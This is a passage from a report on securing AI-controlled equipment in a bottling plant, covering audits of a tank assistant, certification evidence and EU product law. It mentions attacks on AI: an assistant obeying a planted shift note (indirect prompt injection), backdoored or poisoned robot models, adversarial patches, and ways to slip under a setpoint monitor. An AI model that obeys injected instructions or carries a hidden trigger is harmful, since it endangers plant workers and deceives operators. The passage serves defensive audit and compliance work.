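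The certifiable standards are strongest on passwords, software flaws and network traffic, and weakest on the planted shift note, which is the easiest attack in the table to carry out. The CISA principles mention every threat but set no pass mark, so an owner could claim to follow them after a single afternoon of testing.

The bottler could sensibly combine IEC 62443, for the plant's zones and equipment, with ISO/IEC 42001, for managing the AI systems. It could then draw on ISO/IEC 27090 and the CISA principles for the AI-specific threats in its risk assessment. A small company may not want to pay for certificates, but it can use the same documents for its own audits.

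### Auditing the tank assistant

Suppose the bottler claims that the assistant can write only the tank's setpoint, within the gateway's limits, and that a monitor will catch a setpoint that is wrong for the product. An auditor needs current settings, records of past use and a live test, because a written policy shows only what the bottler intended.

The auditor first exports the assistant's permissions from the gateway and compares them with the approved list. The auditor then asks for the record of the last access review and of every change to the gateway's rules since then. If someone raised the upper limit from 70 to 75 °C in May, the record should include the reason and the name of an approver other than the person who made the change.

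The live test uses the assistant's account while the tank holds only water:

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| With the setpoint at 60 °C, request 61 °C | Accepted and logged |
| Ten minutes later, request ten increases of 1 °C within a minute | Only the first accepted |
| With the setpoint steady at 75 °C, request 76 °C | Refused |
| Write to the heater's power or an alarm limit | Refused |
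| Connect directly to the PLC from the plant server | Blocked by the firewall |

The first attempt checks that the account works, because the refusals would prove nothing if someone had disabled it for the day of the audit. The third attempt uses 76 °C instead of 95 °C because a jump to 95 °C would break both the range rule and the limit on the rate of change, so a refusal would not show that the range rule works.

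The auditor then looks at past changes. At 40 changes a day, the assistant makes 3,600 in a 90-day quarter. If the auditor picks 60 at random and traces each one from the PLC back to the gateway's log, finding no mismatch gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the changes lack a matching entry. But if an intruder made a single unauthorized change, the sample would have less than a 2% chance of including it. Software should therefore compare all 3,600 changes with the log, and the auditor should use the manual sample to check the software. Both comparisons depend on synchronized clocks, so the clock synchronization control in ISO/IEC 27001 matters here.

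The auditor should also ask for the latest injection-test results, because none of this shows whether the assistant obeys planted notes. The auditor should then check that the hash of the tested model matches that of the model now running.

Showing that the monitor works requires separate evidence. Suppose the monitor reads the setpoint from the PLC once a minute and raises an alarm if the setpoint is more than 2 °C above what the product needs. Staff could run 20 drills during the quarter, on different shifts, by raising the setpoint by 3 °C with water in the tank. If all 20 raise an alarm within two minutes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 86% of such deviations. The drills don't test whether the monitor would catch an attacker who stays within 2 °C or changes the product name in the order system.

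The auditor should also count false alarms and look for gaps in the monitor's records. A working monitor records 1,440 readings a day, so a missing hour is easy to find. The control also depends on people answering the alarms. If all 20 drills raised an alarm but nobody answered three that went off at night, the control failed even though the software worked. Sending the alarm to a phone might fix this, and the next audit should include more night drills.

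The same evidence can help meet several standards. The permissions and logs are relevant to ISO/IEC 27001 and to the IEC 62443 requirements on use control and timely response. The monitoring records are also relevant to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST has published a table that matches its AI risk framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. This helps an organization reuse evidence, though clauses on the same topic may have different requirements.

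### What a certificate proves

Critics of certification argue that it rewards a well-documented process even if the controls wouldn't stop an attacker. The standards partly support this criticism. ISO/IEC 42001 notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". An organization can choose a narrow scope, justify leaving out a control and accept a risk that an outsider would consider reckless. The auditor usually examines samples and doesn't try to break in, so a plant could pass with a detector that has a complete maintenance record but that nobody has tested against an attack.

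Defenders of certification reply that controls lapse when nobody checks them. Someone opens a firewall rule for a test and forgets it, an engineer leaves with a working password, or a model update changes how the assistant responds to notes. Suppose a plant has 20 controls and each has a 2% chance of lapsing in any month. After a year without checks, about four will have lapsed on average. If staff check and repair all of them every three months, about one will have lapsed by the time of each check. A penetration test, in which specialists attack a system with permission, shows how the controls performed that week but doesn't repair those that lapse afterwards.

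The reply is persuasive about regular checks, but a yearly auditor's visit is a weak substitute for them. If four of the 20 controls have lapsed and the auditor samples five, there is a 28% chance that all five are working. In this example, the plant relies mostly on its own quarterly checks to find lapsed controls. The certificate mainly gives management a reason to keep doing those checks.

An assessment can cover both a plant's security processes and its resistance to attack. IEC 62443-2-2 combines the plant's technical security level with the maturity of the processes that maintain it, so strong equipment can't fully compensate for neglected procedures. The bottler can do something similar by making attack tests part of its management system. An auditor would then ask when staff last ran a test with a planted note, what happened and whether they fixed the cause of any failure.

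### Whether certified organizations have fewer incidents

There is little direct evidence that certification reduces incidents. PECB, a certification business with a commercial interest in the matter, has promoted the claim that none of the companies that suffered the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 was certified to ISO/IEC 27001. The absence of certified companies may mean very little. If 5% of the companies large enough to make such a list were certified, and certification had no effect, a list of 20 breaches would contain no certified company about 36% of the time.

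Pandey's thesis compares certified and non-certified organizations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to prevention. All three matter in the packing plant, and the finding helps in deciding what to inspect first. But a study that starts from breached organizations can't by itself show how much certification lowers the risk, because that also requires knowing how many similar organizations were not breached.

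*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found a statistically significant positive reaction in the companies' share prices. Investors may have expected certification to lead to fewer breaches, or simply to more customers.

The evidence for the controls themselves is somewhat better. In survey data from Israeli firms, adopting more security controls reduced the likelihood of a breach, after the analysis accounted for firms often investing in security in response to attacks. This supports doing the work the standards describe, with or without a certificate.

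A convincing study of certification would follow similar plants before and after some of them became certified. It would also have to account for improvements in monitoring, which may raise the number of recorded incidents because the plant notices more of them. For AI systems that control equipment, there are probably too few certified plants and confirmed attacks for such a study yet. A bottler choosing between two robot suppliers should therefore ask each for the scope of its certificate, its statement of applicability and its latest attack-test results, including the tests it failed.

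## Meeting European product law and the draft AI cybersecurity standard

A company that sells a robot in the European Union must meet EU product law, whereas the bottler can choose whether to seek a certificate. The Machinery Regulation covers physical harm, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software, and the AI Act covers AI systems that could endanger people or their rights. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, not the plant that uses the product.

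| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for uses listed in the act, such as safety components in the water supply |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, including security updates |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and matching requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

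### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a manufacturer is anyone who makes a machine and sells it under their own name, or who makes one for their own use. A bare robot arm usually counts as partly completed machinery because it cannot perform a specific task. The packing cell is the complete machine, and its manufacturer is the integrator if it delivers the finished cell, or the bottler if its own engineers assemble the cell from parts.

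The bottler can also take on a manufacturer's duties by making a substantial modification. A software change can qualify, but only if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk that calls for further protection. For example, raising the arm's speed might qualify if the plant then needed a second light curtain and had to alter the safety controller to use it. Installing a new VLA probably would not qualify if the arm moved no faster and stayed within the same space.

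A company that supplies only the VLA does not make machinery, but it would have duties under this regulation if it sold software separately as a safety component, meaning software whose purpose includes a safety function. A monitor sold to protect workers from the arm could qualify, but the model that packs the bottles normally would not.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products placed on the EU market and doesn't cover those a company makes only for its own use. If the bottler built the tank assistant itself and never supplied it to anyone, nobody has a manufacturer's duties for the assistant as a whole. Companies that sold the bottler software for the assistant still have duties for their own products.

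### Protection against corruption

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires protection against corruption, here meaning unwanted changes to hardware, software or data. Connecting another device, on site or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must provide information about its installed safety software and collect evidence of any intervention in it, whether legitimate or not.

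Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must provide a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after delivery, and the log must cover five years from each upload.

Some general safety requirements also help during an attack. Losing the network connection must not make the machine start unexpectedly, prevent it from stopping, or make it drop or throw what it is holding. If the machine meets this requirement, staff can disconnect the cell computer without creating a new danger. The manufacturer must also take precautions against ejected objects, such as a bottle thrown past the light curtain.

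The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. However, the regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human action after a stop, if this creates no hazard. The packing cell should not use this exception, because its fallback is meant to keep control until a person resets it.

ISO 10218, the voluntary international safety standard for industrial robots, gives manufacturers more detail. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 the complete application and cell. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects the robot's safety. They therefore cover a flaw that lets an intruder swing the arm into a worker, but not a backdoor that makes the robot put bottles in the wrong cartons.

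### Security updates and reports

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", including robots, controllers and commercial software. Most of its obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026). From then on, manufacturers must protect data, commands, programs and configuration against unauthorized changes. They must also fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates during a support period, which should reflect the product's expected time in use and is normally at least five years. Plant equipment often stays in service much longer than that, so before buying a robot, the bottler should check when its support ends.

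Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must report it (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*).

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires the manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month. The reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and a national incident response team.

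The 24 hours can start with a customer's complaint or a media report, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for exploited flaws. It can be hard to decide when a manufacturer is aware of exploitation, as with the uncorroborated claim that someone had exploited the PolyScope flaw. The reporting duty had not yet begun when that claim appeared, but a manufacturer facing a similar claim now would have to assess it quickly and should record why it did or did not report.

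Some official advice is less precise than the law. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report, but the duty Ravia and Hammer describe applies to manufacturers. It also says manufacturers are responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's July guidance limits this duty to the support period, and only the reporting duty continues afterwards. The guidance is not binding, but market surveillance authorities are likely to use it.

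### Article 15 after the July amendments

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but applies only to AI systems that the act classifies as high-risk. Its fifth paragraph requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This requirement covers most forms of runtime compromise.

An AI component in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, clarified that AI used only for purposes such as automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

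The packing cell's VLA automates a task, but it might still count as a safety component because the robot could throw a bottle at someone if the VLA failed. Even then, the VLA would be high-risk only if the cell needed a third-party assessment. An ordinary robot cell with conventional safety devices generally doesn't need one, so the manufacturer should document how it classified the VLA.

The amendments also delayed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table above. They moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so Article 15 no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a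 machine.

From January 2027, manufacturers must protect a machine's safety software against corruption, but the specific requirements on poisoned training data and adversarial inputs may not apply until August 2028, about 18 months later.

Systems still covered directly by the AI Act have a grace period. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. A private water company could therefore buy an AI safety component in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 15. The grace period spares providers from reworking existing designs, but it also gives them a reason to avoid significant improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

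### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15 names five kinds of attack but does not describe how to test for them. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282, is meant to supply this detail. Under the draft, the provider of the AI system first describes how and where the system will operate and which assets need protection. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant and chooses measures.

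| Attack | Example in the packing plant | Most relevant testing in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Malicious demonstrations teach the VLA a trigger | Poisoning resistance |
| Model poisoning | The supplier trains the VLA from a base model with a backdoor | Poisoning resistance |
| Evasion | A patch beside the conveyor misleads the VLA | Adversarial |
| Confidentiality attack | Someone extracts process details from the assistant's answers | Confidentiality |
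| Model flaw | Someone exploits the assistant's habit of confusing Fahrenheit with Celsius | Model or algorithm exploitation |

The draft has separate provisions on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of these attacks. Against an adversarial patch, for example, the VLA's supplier might prevent some failures by including patches in the training images and detect others with a monitor. The response might be to stop the arm. Staff could then remove the patch, and the supplier could retrain the model to resolve the weakness. Control means limiting the consequences over time so that the system can keep operating at an acceptable risk, for instance by reducing the arm's speed.

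The draft covers prompt injection in less detail. Its definition of indirect prompt injection fits the planted shift note exactly, but the draft puts all threats specific to generative AI in one subsection of about a page, without separate headings for the five kinds of measure.

The testing provisions cover assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, when to retest a system, and acceptance criteria. The assumptions matter because an adversarial patch designed with full access to a model can be much more effective than one designed without it. A buyer should ask which attackers the tests simulated, since the result alone does not show this. The provider must also document the threats, risks, security measures, tests and instructions for use.

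The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a VLA could comply with the draft while running on a computer with a default password. It also lets a provider substitute another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while the techniques are immature, but it means assessors have to review the documentation.

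The draft standard, prEN 18282, may still change. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and in June CEN-CENELEC listed 12 January 2027 as its publication date. The draft did not have harmonized status. A finished standard gives manufacturers a presumption of conformity only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal. If that happens, the standard could also help robot manufacturers, because the July amendments let them use harmonized AI Act standards until machinery has its own AI standards.

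### An exploited flaw in the packing cell

Suppose an intruder uses a flaw in the robot arm's network service to run code. The bottler reports this to the robot's manufacturer at 10:00 on Monday 9 November 2026, and the manufacturer accepts that the flaw was exploited.

| Deadline | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Bottler | Make the cell safe, preserve evidence and contact the manufacturer |
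| 10:00 on 10 November | Robot manufacturer | Send the early warning |
| 10:00 on 12 November | Robot manufacturer | Send the full notification |
| 4 December, if a fix is available on 20 November | Robot manufacturer | Send the final report |

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it. The bottler should record when it contacted the manufacturer, in case the two later disagree about when the 24 hours began. If another company supplied the vulnerable software, both it and the manufacturer may have to report the flaw, because both their products contain it.

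The bottler has to report under the Cyber Resilience Act only if it is also the manufacturer of a product on the market. It may have to report under the NIS2 Directive, which EU countries implement in national law and which covers many medium-sized and large food producers. NIS2 also requires an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours, but for significant incidents affecting the company's own services. As an employer, the bottler must keep the equipment safe for its workers even if no one has to report the incident.

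Suppose the intruder had instead replaced the VLA through the supplier's update service. According to TechTarget, severe incidents include the introduction or execution of malicious code in a product. A file of altered weights may contain no malicious code in the usual sense, but that should not stop the supplier from reporting the incident, because the Cyber Resilience Act also covers severe incidents that affect a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions.

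It is less clear whether the planted shift note would count as exploitation of a vulnerability. The assistant's tendency to obey the note is a weakness that someone has used, but it is common in language models and the supplier may have no complete fix. If no corrective measure becomes available, the 14-day period for the final report does not begin.

### Overlapping duties and unchecked weights

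Signed updates and a log of software changes help a manufacturer comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act through the Cyber Resilience Act, if its EU declaration of conformity covers them. The AI requirements due in the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 must reflect the AI Act's rules on serious incidents, so a robot manufacturer could then have to report one attack under two laws.

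None of the provisions described here from the three laws explicitly requires checking that a robot's running model weights match the approved ones. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because its duty to protect stored data and programs should cover a model file. But a manufacturer might try to meet that duty by verifying an update's signature at installation. That check would miss weights altered later in memory. The draft standard describes model poisoning as an attack on pre-trained components used in training, and none of its testing headings mentions weights altered after installation.

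The Machinery Regulation could cover a model's weights if they are critical for safety. In the packing cell, however, the manufacturer could argue that the weights are not critical, because the light curtain and safety controller protect people whatever the VLA does. Keeping safety functions independent of AI is good engineering, but it weakens the legal case for checking the model. The bottler should therefore make the check a condition of its contract with the supplier.
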